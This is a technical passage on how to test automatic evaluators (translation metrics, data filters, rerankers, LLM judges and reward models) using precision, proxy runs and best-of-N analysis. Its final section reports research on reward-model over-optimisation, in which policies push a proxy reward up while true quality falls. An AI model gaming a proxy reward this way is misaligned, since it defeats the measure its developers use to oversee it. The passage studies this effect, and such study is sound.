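### Why precision depends on the pool

Let $g$ be the share of good items in the pool and $f$ the share of bad items that pass. Then

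$$P = \frac{R\,g}{R\,g + f\,(1-g)}.$$

At its best cut-off, MetricX-23-QE-XL had a precision of 77.9% and a recall of 83.4% on data where 64% of the translations were good. These figures imply that it passes 42% of the bad translations ($f = 0.42$). Suppose a developer applies it to 1,000 translations from a web crawl in which only 20% are good. At the same rates, 167 of the 200 good translations pass, but so do 337 of the 800 bad ones, so precision is only 33%.

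The same formula in terms of odds shows what the filter contributes:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{R}{f}\cdot\frac{g}{1-g}$$

For this metric, $R/f$ is 1.98, so the filter roughly doubles the odds that an item is good, whatever the odds were before. The filter would need an $R/f$ of about 14 to reach 78% precision in the poorer pool.

| Share of good items in the pool | MetricX-23-QE-XL, cut-off −3.57 | MetricX-23-QE-XL, cut-off −5.45 | GEMBA-MQM |
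|---|---|---|---|
| 64% (the test data) | 78% | 73% | 82% |
| 40% | 57% | 51% | 64% |
| 20% | 33% | 28% | 40% |
| 5% | 9% | 8% | 12% |

All rows but the first depend on $R$ and $f$ staying the same in the new pool, so that good and bad items each pass as often as they did in the test. This is doubtful because the bad translations in a WMT study are the mistakes of competent systems, whereas a web crawl also contains text in the wrong language and sentences paired with the wrong translation. Some of these errors should be easier to detect than a subtle mistranslation, which would make the table too pessimistic.

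But a metric can miss kinds of noise that were absent from its training data. In *There's no Data Like Better Data*, Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) mixed artificial noise into real English–German sentence pairs and set the cut-off so that half of the mixture passed. Their QE metric, BLEURT-QE, passed only 8% of the pairs mismatched by shuffling. But it passed 44% of the pairs in the wrong language, and 48% or 64% of the pairs where one side was a copy of the other, depending on which side was the copy. Bicleaner AI, a tool built to clean web crawls, passed none of the wrong-language or copied pairs. BLEURT-QE's underlying model is multilingual and has no information about which language each side should be in. A developer who starts from a raw crawl should therefore remove such noise with a dedicated tool before using a metric.

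The surest way to avoid relying on the assumption is to label a random sample of what the filter keeps from the actual pool. With 400 labelled items and a true precision near 78%, the precision estimate will usually be within four percentage points of the true value. Estimating recall also requires labelling a sample of the rejected items, which is useful for seeing what kinds of text the filter rejects. BLEURT-QE, for example, rejected many Bible verses, probably because their language is archaic.

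How people label the sample also matters. Perrella and colleagues evaluated one set of human ratings as if it were a metric. The raters had scored translations on a 0–100 slider without marking individual errors. Their ratings had an F-score of 75.2 against MQM, in which annotators do mark errors. This was slightly below every main automatic metric, although the comparison covered only about 70% of the translations. For decisions near the cut-off, it is safer to have annotators mark errors.

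### From good items to good training data

The second test is necessary because a training set can be useful for reasons that aren't visible in any single item. Studies from 2021 to 2024 reached different conclusions for different kinds of data.

In translation, the items that people rate highly seem to train better models. Peter and colleagues started from WMT's training data, which the organisers had already cleaned, and used various methods to select half of it. They trained a translation model with 551 million parameters from scratch on each selected half. The table gives the models' COMET-22 scores on the 2023 test sets.

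| Training data | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 81.8 | 79.7 |
| Random half | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| Best half by Bicleaner AI | 82.2 | 80.3 |
| Best half by CometKiwi | 82.9 | 82.5 |
| Best half by BLEURT-QE | 83.5 | 82.2 |

The random half is an important control because a filter changes the amount of data as well as its quality. For English–German, halving the data at random lowered the score by 1.0 points, while keeping the half selected with BLEURT-QE raised it by 1.7. The effect of selecting pairs with BLEURT-QE, rather than at random, was therefore 2.7 points. BLEURT-QE's segment-level correlation with human ratings was only 0.38, so a modest correlation can be enough for a filter.

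On a test set of technical talks, filtering brought no improvement in several language directions. No people judged the translations, and metric interference may have inflated the scores of the filtered models. But BLEU and chrF showed the same trend, so interference probably doesn't explain all of the gains.

CLIP models score how well a caption matches an image. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found that a CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, did not predict how well it filtered training data. They used each model to filter a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs, trained a new model on the result and measured the new model's ImageNet accuracy. One model whose own ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower than that of OpenAI's CLIP was just as good a filter.

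The quality of the filter's own training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million good pairs and replaced more and more of them with unfiltered web data. The filters' accuracy on their original task declined gradually, but as soon as a small part of their training data was unfiltered, the datasets they selected became much worse, only slightly better than unfiltered data. Someone who checked such a filter only on its original task would have noticed little wrong.

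Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested human judgement of web text directly in *DataComp-LM*. Sixteen graduate students and professors in AI labelled 499 web documents as good or bad for training a language model, with three labels per document. The researchers then measured how well various filters agreed with the majority label, using ROC-AUC, the probability that a filter scores a random good document above a random bad one. For each filter, they also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the documents it kept and tested the model on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

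AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether a document is helpful, agreed with the human labels most often, about 82% of the time, but the model trained on the data it selected scored only about 28.5. Several filters based on fastText, a simple, fast text classifier, produced models that scored above 31. The fastText filters that produced the best and worst models both agreed with the human labels about 73% of the time, so their agreement rates didn't show which filter was better.

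Human labels may still have value. The annotators agreed with each other only 71% of the time, the study covered few filters, and in a separate comparison AskLLM did better than no quality filter (28.6 to 27.5). But a developer who chose the filter that agreed best with the human labels would have chosen badly. Li and colleagues suspect that the documents people pick are not diverse enough. That is plausible, because a person who labels one document at a time cannot see how many similar documents the corpus already has. Human ratings are a better guide for translation data, perhaps because a translation pair is a direct example of what the model should do.

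It is just as easy to choose the wrong examples to define "good" for a classifier. Li and colleagues trained fastText to distinguish ordinary web pages from a reference set, then trained models with 7 billion parameters on the 10% of pages it ranked highest. The model scored 35.7 when the reference set was Wikipedia, lower than the 36.9 for RefinedWeb, a web dataset made without a quality classifier. It scored 41.0 when the reference set was a mixture of instruction-following examples and popular explanations from Reddit.

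Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, offer an explanation. An ideal classifier of this type ranks a document $x$ by the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

so a document can score highly because it is unlike most of the web, and not only because it resembles the reference set. When the researchers filtered more strictly, models usually got better at school science questions. For most reference sets, however, they eventually got worse at predicting the text of the reference set itself. The filter was helping mainly by removing bad pages, not by finding pages like the reference set.

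In the most striking result, strict filtering beat loose filtering. A model trained on the filtered data, which was the top 1% according to one classifier, scored 53.8% on those questions, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the "high-quality" set. That set was the top 20% of a web crawl, chosen by an earlier classifier, so the result is less surprising than beating a hand-picked corpus would have been.

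### A toxicity classifier as a filter

A filter can also achieve its purpose but cause harm elsewhere. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues removed toxic documents from C4, a large web corpus, using Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. They then trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on the remaining documents.

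The filter reduced toxicity by the measure it targeted. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt scored as toxic fell from 44% to 17%, and human raters agreed that the output had become less toxic. But the model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, falling to about the level of a model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%.

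The model's predictions worsened more for text about actresses than about actors, more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces this kind of harm to the classifiers' training data, where text that mentions minority identities or is written in African-American English often carries the label "toxic". A filter with this bias removes harmless text by and about these groups, so the model has less of it to learn from.

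After strong filtering, the classifier also became less useful for measuring toxicity. Human raters judged most of the outputs it scored as very likely toxic to be harmless. Of the strictest model's outputs with a toxicity score above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Part of this follows from the base-rate formula. When truly toxic outputs become rare, false alarms make up a larger share of what the classifier flags, even if the false-alarm rate stays the same.

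A developer can look for this problem before training by comparing how much text passes the filter in each dialect, topic and source. If the filter removes far more from one group than from the others, people should read a sample of what it removed. After training, the developer should measure the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) separately for each group. Welbl and colleagues warn, though, that a small difference in loss does not prove that there is no bias.

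### What small training runs cost

Testing a filter by training a full-size model on its output is usually too expensive, so developers train small "proxy" models and assume that the best filter at small scale will also be the best at large scale. (Developers filtering a small fine-tuning set can often skip the proxy and train the real model.) Li and colleagues published how long such runs would take on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. They also correlated the scores of ten data-selection methods at each smaller scale with their scores at 7 billion parameters.

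| Parameters | Training tokens | H100 hours per run | Correlation with the 7-billion scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 0.838 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 0.956 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 0.982 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | – |

Recent practice is close to the second row but uses more data. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens for each filter, which would take roughly 600 H100 hours at the speed in the table.

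*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), the largest open study of whether such rankings hold, trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets, many of which differed only in their quality filter. The project used about 820,000 H100 hours. Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better dataset at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs, with roughly 2% of the compute. By the conversion for normal variables, 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, close to the figure for the smallest models in the table. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better with the same compute.

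### When the ranking of filters holds

An accuracy of 80% over all pairs is less reassuring when choosing between two good filters, because close pairs are the hardest to rank correctly. Magnusson and colleagues found that results depend on how the spread between datasets compares with the noise between repeated runs. Even at 1 billion parameters, accuracy on a task could vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. At that level of noise, the difference between two filters has a standard deviation of 2.8 points with one run each, or 1.6 points with three runs each. A one-point advantage on one task in one run is therefore no reason to prefer a filter.

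The choice of benchmark also matters, because small models answer many questions no better than chance, and their accuracy on those questions cannot distinguish one dataset from another. Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions from the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model starts answering correctly. With such measures, models that used 0.01% of the target's compute could predict more than 80% of the pairs on several benchmarks, including two for programming. On two mathematics benchmarks, predictions remained close to chance with either measure. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that loss on generic text correlates poorly with performance on later tasks, so it is not a safe substitute for these measures.

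The training settings can also change which dataset looks better. Researchers usually train every proxy model with the same settings to keep the comparison fair, but the team that trains the large model will tune the settings to the chosen dataset. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a dataset with a version from which they had removed more repeated text. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, reversed their ranking.

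Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate $\eta$. If $\ell$ is the loss on the training data and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the loss on separate validation text, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell^{\top} H\,\nabla \ell,$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures whether learning from the training data also helps with the validation text. The second depends on the size of the step and can outweigh the first when $\eta$ is large. With a very small $\eta$, the first term decides the ranking.

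Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets and tuned the larger models separately for each one. The rank correlation between the small and large models' results across datasets was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at the low rates, even though the low-rate models themselves were poor. The method favors datasets that resemble the validation text, so a developer has to choose validation text that matches the final model's purpose.

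Li and colleagues had reported that the benefits of better data were largely independent of the training settings, and the two findings do not necessarily conflict. A large difference between datasets can still appear at a poorly chosen learning rate that hides a small one. Repeating the comparison at a second learning rate is a simple way to check whether the order changes.

Small runs can also favour filters that are too strict for a large run. A filter that keeps 1% of a corpus may leave enough text for a small model, but a large model would have to read the same text many times. In the 2026 study of multilingual classifiers, the researchers had to repeat the Arabic data ten times when they kept only 10% of it. Wang and colleagues tested only training without repetition, so their result does not cover this case. Li and colleagues dealt with it by shrinking the pool along with the model,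 so that the raw pool has about 57 times as many tokens as the training run needs at every scale. A developer's small runs should likewise use the same ratio as the planned large run.

Proxy models can also select the training data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses small models to estimate how individual training examples affect performance on two tasks, then trains a model with 760 million parameters on the most helpful examples. The selected examples worked better than random ones for every proxy size, although the benefit began to shrink when the proxy used a quarter of the large model's computing budget.

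By Li and colleagues' figures, a developer could compare five filters and the unfiltered data at 412 million parameters, with three runs each, in 468 H100 hours. Repeating the best two filters and the unfiltered data at 1.4 billion parameters, again with three runs each, would take another 2,160 hours. The total is less than the compute needed for one run at 7 billion parameters. The results would be good evidence for a model of about 7 billion parameters, but applying them to a much larger model would require extrapolation, since the largest models in the published comparisons discussed here had 7 billion parameters.

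## Testing an evaluator as a reranker

A filter judges each item on its own, but a reranker picks one output from several for the same input. To test an evaluator for this job, a developer collects several candidates for each of a few hundred inputs, has people rate them, and looks up how people rated the candidate that the evaluator scored highest. The average of those ratings means little without two others: the average quality $\bar q_0$ that the developer would get without the evaluator, and the average quality $\bar q_{\text{best}}$ of the candidates that people rated highest. Together they give the share of the possible gain that the evaluator captures:

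$$\text{share} = \frac{\bar q_{\text{evaluator}}-\bar q_0}{\bar q_{\text{best}}-\bar q_0}$$

Unlike the best-of-$N$ formula, which forecasts a gain from a correlation, this needs no assumption about the shape of the scores.

### Choosing among 15 translations

Perrella and colleagues ran such a test on WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data, which has 1,177 source segments with translations from 15 systems, all scored with MQM. They counted how often a metric's top choice had the best human score or tied for it. This happened for 30% to 43% of the segments with the main metrics, and for 29% with a random baseline.

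That count treats a narrow miss as a complete failure, so the average MQM score of the chosen translations is more informative. It was −3.74 for the random baseline, −2.30 for GEMBA-MQM and −0.67 for the humans' own choices. GEMBA-MQM therefore achieved 1.44 points of a possible 3.07-point improvement over the random baseline, or 47%.

Both ends of this scale are slightly too high. The baseline gives each translation system a random average score, so it mostly picks from the same few systems, which happened to be better than most. Choosing at random would score −4.21, the average of all the translations, and measured from there GEMBA-MQM's share is 54%. The top of the scale, −0.67, is unattainable because the same ratings were used to pick the winners and to score them. A translation whose errors the annotator overlooked is likely to win, and a second annotator would probably find some of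 those errors.

The table shows reranking and filtering results from the same data side by side. It includes only evaluators that work without a reference, and it shows the share of the possible gain, measured from −4.21.

| Evaluator | F-score as a filter | Top choice is among the best | Mean MQM of top choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 81.6 | 43% | −2.30 | 54% |
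| CometKiwi-XL | 78.6 | 39% | −2.60 | 45% |
| COMET-QE | 77.6 | 37% | −2.66 | 44% |
| MetricX-23-QE-XL | 79.6 | 36% | −2.83 | 39% |
| COMET-QE-MQM | 78.7 | 34% | −3.59 | 18% |
| Translation-only sentinel | 78.9 | 29% | −3.83 | 11% |
| Source-only sentinel | 78.0 | 26% | −4.21 | 0% |

COMET-QE-MQM, a relative of COMET-QE with further training on MQM scores, is a better filter than COMET-QE but a much worse reranker. The same is true in English–German, where COMET-QE-MQM leads as a filter by 74.1 to 70.3 but picks translations that average −4.82, against −3.84 for COMET-QE. In Hebrew–English the two are level as filters, but COMET-QE-MQM's choices (−2.32) are barely better than the average translation (−2.35). MetricX-23-QE-XL, which Perrella and colleagues recommend for filtering, is also a worse reranker than COMET-QE and CometKiwi-XL.

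The sentinel results suggest why. The translation-only sentinel scores a translation without seeing the source text, so it cannot detect a mistranslation, yet it does slightly better than COMET-QE-MQM as a filter. It has presumably learned which kinds of text tend to contain errors. That helps with filtering but hardly helps with reranking. The additional training may have taught COMET-QE-MQM more such cues, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

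Perrella and colleagues also tried reference-based metrics in an MBR-like set-up, using the other systems' translations in place of the reference. MetricX-23-XL picked one of the best translations 41% of the time in Chinese–English, compared with 36% for its reference-free version. It also did better in the other two language pairs (48.2% to 45.6% and 63.7% to 63.3%).

The main weakness of the test, which Perrella and colleagues acknowledge, is that each candidate came from a different system. A reranker normally chooses among candidates from one model, often hundreds of them rather than 12 to 15, and these are usually harder to tell apart. The MBR result is probably the least likely to carry over to one model's candidates, because 15 independent systems rarely all make the same mistake, while one model may repeat a mistake in most of its candidates, and MBR decoding then favours candidates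 that contain it.

### Human ratings of reranked translations

In an older experiment, *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) generated up to 200 candidates per sentence from a single model and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. It compared this approach with beam search, the standard method, which looks for the translation with the highest probability under the model. Annotators rated the translations from 1 to 5.

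| Test set | COMET, beam search | COMET, reranked | Human rating, beam search | Human rating, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | 0.580 | 0.601 | 4.28 | 4.19 |
| English–Russian, large model | 0.536 | 0.621 | 3.62 | 3.25 |
| English–German, small model | 0.303 | 0.407 | 3.68 | 3.67 |
| English–French, small model | 0.481 | 0.555 | 3.92 | 3.63 |

On all four test sets, COMET, a close relative of COMET-QE, rose while human ratings fell, though one of the falls was trivial. A separate annotation of individual errors confirmed the decline for the large models. In English–Russian, critical errors rose from 49 to 80. BLEU also dropped sharply, from 36.0 to 29.8 for the large English–German model, a warning sign that was available without annotators.

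COMET-QE captured 44% of the possible gain in the test with 15 systems but failed here, probably in part because the baseline was different. Perrella and colleagues compared a metric's choice with an average candidate, but a developer who does not rerank would publish the beam search output, which is usually better than a random sample from the model. A reranker can therefore improve a lot on the average candidate and still make the product worse. With 200 candidates, there are also more chances that a bad translation gets a high score by mistake.

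Reranking did better than beam search when the researchers combined four QE metrics with the model's own probability and tuned the weights to maximise COMET on separate data. Human raters scored the reranked translations higher on all four test sets, significantly so for the two small models. In English–Russian, major errors fell from 239 to 141. A mistake that raises one metric's score may not raise the others', which would explain why the combination was safer than a single metric.

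### Blind spots that reranking exposes

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used reranking to find weaknesses in metrics. They sampled 100 translations per sentence from German–English and English–German models, used MBR decoding with different metrics to select among them, and examined the selected translations. With COMET, the selected translation often had a wrong number or a misspelt name, even when most of the samples had it right. In one case, it gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band.

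After correcting for false alarms, they found errors in 4.4% of numbers when they chose candidates with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, a variant of chrF. The rate was 7.2% with the standard COMET model and 16.6% with a version trained on MQM scores. As with COMET-QE-MQM, the model trained on the more careful human ratings was worse for choosing among candidates.

To measure the blind spot, Amrhein and Sennrich took a good translation, changed one detail, and recorded how far its MBR score fell while the 100 samples stayed the same. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. An earlier WMT check had found that COMET mostly preferred a correct translation to a copy with swapped numbers. The two findings are compatible because COMET penalises a wrong number, but so lightly that a candidate with the wrong year and slightly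 better wording elsewhere can still get the highest score. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so a check that changes only one detail can miss this problem.

A correlation study would probably have missed this blind spot too. Beam search outputs contained the fewest errors in numbers of any decoding method in the experiment, so a study of ordinary system outputs would have few examples of them. Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET with about 61,000 artificial examples of wrong numbers and names. This reduced the blind spot without removing it, but COMET's system-level correlation with human ratings changed by no more than 0.006 on average, so the correlation barely reflected the improvement.

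The metrics used in both experiments are outdated, but the method is still useful and takes little effort. A developer can read a hundred cases in which the reranker chose something other than the default output and look for a recurring type of error.

### Language models as judges of each other's answers

For language models, the most direct test is JETTS, a benchmark that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. Each question has ten candidate answers from the same model. One is the greedy answer, which the model produces by taking the most probable next token at every step, and nine are random samples. The score, "normalized helpfulness", is the share of the possible gain over the greedy answer that the judge achieves, so a judge that does worse than no reranking gets a negative score.

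Zhou and colleagues tested ten judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and instruction-following answers from eight models. Picking an answer at random scored −0.193, because the average sample is that much worse than the greedy answer. The best judge, Skywork-Critic 70B, scored 0.177, and the best conventional reward model scored 0.113. Four of the ten judges scored below zero.

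RewardBench, the usual benchmark, measures how often an evaluator prefers the better of two answers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic is only 4 points less accurate on it than the 70-billion version, but its gain on JETTS is 0.039, less than a quarter of the larger model's. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so an evaluator can often identify the better one by its formatting or style. Answers from one model offer fewer such clues.

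The results also varied by task. Judges mostly hurt performance on code, helped modestly on mathematics and helped most on instruction following. Within instruction following, they helped on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo picks the better answer, but not on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer followed the instructions. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from preferences the judges share with GPT-4 Turbo.

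How the judge rates the answers also matters. Judges that scored each answer from 1 to 5 often gave the top score to many of the ten answers, and sometimes to all of them, so the choice among those answers was random. Comparing every pair of answers usually worked better, but it takes 45 comparisons for ten answers and 4,950 for a hundred.

JETTS tests judges in both reranking and step-by-step search. In the search, the model writes ten possible first lines, the judge keeps the best five, and the model continues each in two ways. This selection and continuation repeat until the answers are complete. The best judge scored 0.138 in search, below the 0.195 scored by a process reward model, a small evaluator trained to score unfinished solutions. Results in reranking and search were strongly correlated, so Zhou and colleagues suggest using only the reranking test, which takes less computation,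 to assess evaluators for both uses, except for evaluators built to judge individual steps.

An evaluator that can pick good answers may not be able to explain how to improve bad ones. In revision, the judge writes a critique and the model uses it to revise its answer, up to nine times. With every judge tested, the final answers were worse on average than either the greedy answers or those chosen by plain reranking. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found judges praising wrong answers for being easy to follow and criticising correct ones for minor style problems, which sometimes led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

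### Why a test with few candidates does not settle the result for many

A developer might test a reranker with four candidate answers and then use it with a hundred. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is risky when answers are either right or wrong.

Their analysis uses the evaluator's ROC curve. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers that score above it, $T$, against the share of wrong answers that do, $F$. For a given question, the accuracy of best-of-$N$ depends only on this curve and on $p$, the probability that a single candidate is right. With two candidates, what matters is the area under the curve, the ROC-AUC by which Li and colleagues compared filters (AUC for short):

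$$\text{accuracy}_2 = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\cdot\text{AUC}$$

The first term covers the case where both candidates are right, and the second the case where only one is and the evaluator has to find it. With very many candidates, all the contenders have scores near the maximum, and only the start of the curve matters. If $T'(0)$ is its slope at the origin, accuracy approaches

$$\text{accuracy}_\infty = \frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p + 1-p}.$$

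In a hypothetical example, three evaluators only accept or reject answers, and each has an AUC of 0.8. Each candidate answer has a 30% chance of being right. The final answer is chosen at random from the accepted candidates, or from all the candidates if none are accepted.

| Evaluator | 1 candidate | 2 | 4 | 16 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 60% of right answers, no wrong ones | 30% | 43% | 61% | 96% | 100% |
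| Accepts 80% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones | 30% | 43% | 55% | 63% | 63% |
| Accepts all right answers, 40% of wrong ones | 30% | 43% | 50% | 52% | 52% |

The evaluators are indistinguishable with two candidates, but with 16 their accuracies range from 52% to 96%. Rejecting many right answers does little harm when there are plenty of candidates, but accepting even a modest share of wrong ones limits accuracy however many candidates there are. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that even if a developer knows the exact accuracy at every budget up to some point, and accuracy is still rising there, it may improve no further or may eventually reach 100%.

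They also analyse rejection sampling, which keeps drawing answers until one scores above a threshold. It reaches the same limit as best-of-$N$ and is more accurate for the same average compute, but it is harder to run in parallel and the compute needed for each question is unpredictable.

Evaluators for coding agents show the same divergence. *SWE-World* (2026) used three evaluators to choose among one agent's attempts at real software problems. The agent solved 55.0% of the problems with one attempt. Choosing among eight attempts raised this to 68.2% with the paper's own evaluator, but only to 59.4% and 59.6% with the other two. With one of those two, the solve rate stopped improving at about five attempts, and with the other it fluctuated after three.

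Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tries to predict such limits from a small labelled pilot. For an evaluator that accepts or rejects, let $a$ be the probability that a candidate is both right and accepted, and $s$ the probability that it is accepted at all. If the system gives no answer when it has accepted nothing, its success rate on a question is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

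The bracket is the chance of accepting something, and $a/s$ is the evaluator's precision. Adding candidates cannot raise the result above that precision. Iyengar also shows that the loss from wrongly accepted answers is at most $N$ times the average rate of wrong acceptance. At a rate of 1%, the loss with four candidates is at most 4 percentage points, so the evaluator looks nearly perfect. With a hundred candidates, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing.

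This is consistent with Dorner and colleagues, who rule out extrapolating from accuracy alone. Iyengar's pilot records the evaluator's verdict and the correct label for every candidate, so it can estimate the curve itself. Across seven benchmarks, the method chose budgets that performed within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule of thumb lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. But when the system submitted the highest-scoring candidate, the method's forecasts for much larger budgets were no better than ordinary curve fitting. This kind of selection depends on the very top of the score range, where a small pilot has few examples.

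Iyengar's data also show a pooled figure overstating how well an evaluator ranks attempts at the same problem. On a set of software problems, the evaluator's AUC was 0.79 across all attempts but 0.75 within a single problem. Adding judges is not a reliable remedy either. On one mathematics benchmark, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, so a majority vote would have accepted them.

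### Running the test at full size

The safest course is to test with as many candidates as the product will use. One pool of $N$ candidates per input is enough to estimate the result for every smaller number $k$ as well. *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training evaluators for reasoning problems, gives the formula. Sort the candidates by the evaluator's score, highest first, and let $q_j$ be the true quality of the candidate in position $j$, counting from 1. The expected quality of the evaluator's choice among $k$ candidates is then a weighted sum:

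$$B_k = \sum_{j=1}^{N-k+1} w_j\,q_j, \qquad w_j = \binom{N-j}{k-1}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}$$

This is the average over all subsets of $k$ candidates. The candidate in position $j$ ranks first in a subset when the other $k-1$ members come from the $N-j$ candidates below it. The paper uses 1 and 0 for right and wrong answers, but human ratings work equally well.

In the earlier example, the four translations have MQM penalties of 1, 0, 5 and 7, in the evaluator's order. The expected penalty is 3.25 with one candidate, 1.33 with two, 0.75 with three and 1 with four. The fourth candidate makes the result worse because the set now always includes the evaluator's top-ranked translation, which is not the best one. One input is too little evidence for choosing the number of candidates, but if the average penalty over a few hundred inputs also starts to rise as candidates are added, the developer should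 use fewer.

The formula also reduces the number of human ratings needed. With a pool of 100 candidates and $k=50$, the seven highest-scoring candidates carry more than 99% of the weight, so people don't need to rate the other 93. They should also rate the default output, ideally without knowing which output is which. Measuring the share of the possible gain that reranking achieves still requires rating all 100 candidates to find the best one, which is practical mainly where a program can check the answers.

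Reranking also has to beat methods that take less compute. Where answers are short, such as the result of a calculation, a developer can take the most common answer among the candidates. In JETTS, only the 70-billion-parameter judges improved meaningfully on this majority vote, and only for the weaker models. In a case that Iyengar describes, Llama-3-8B-Instruct made many attempts at each problem in a set of mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%, so a good evaluator could do much better than majority voting there.

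*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, also compares reranking with having the evaluator answer the question itself. Answering directly may work better than choosing among a weaker model's answers, and it takes less compute because the evaluator does not have to read the candidates. Reranking did not help, and sometimes did significant harm, when the majority vote was close to the best possible result. It was worth the extra compute only when the vote left room for improvement and the evaluator was both clearly stronger than the model that wrote the candidates and from a different model family.

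The comparisons should also include a random choice. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) tested a robot-control model that generates several possible actions and picks one by score. It found that the selector available in actual use did worse than picking at random.

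## Why agreement with humans says little about an evaluator's worth as a reward

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models by reinforcement learning, using 13 reward models in turn. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement. One of the 13, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, agreed with ArmoRM on 83% of preference examples, the sixth-highest rate. It improved OLMo-2-1B more than any other reward model did, but it was also the only one that left Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B worse than before training.

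The evaluator's 83% agreement with humans is the same for all these policies, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The result also depends on where training moves the policy, how extreme the scores can get, how far apart they are, and which answers the policy already produces often.

### How quality rises and then falls

Human ratings are too expensive to collect throughout many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated them. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called them gold scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the pairs, and optimised a policy against each smaller model. Two formulas described how the gold score changed with $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from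 the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Setting each derivative to zero gives the peaks:

| Method | Distance $d$ at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ |
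| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |

With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, where it is 1.25 standard deviations above its starting level. Choosing among $N$ candidates moves the policy by $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats, so the best $N$ is about 1,400. In reinforcement learning, the location of the peak is very sensitive to the constants. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 2.5 instead of 2, the KL divergence at the peak is 2.7 times as large.

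The normal-case forecast, $r\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$, is a straight line in $d$, like the best-of-N curve with $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = r\sqrt2$. A correlation measured on the starting policy's outputs therefore helps to estimate $\alpha$ but not $\beta$, which determines where quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

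Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. Their reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise, so a developer who finds the peak gold score by best-of-N reranking cannot use the same number of nats as a limit for reinforcement learning.

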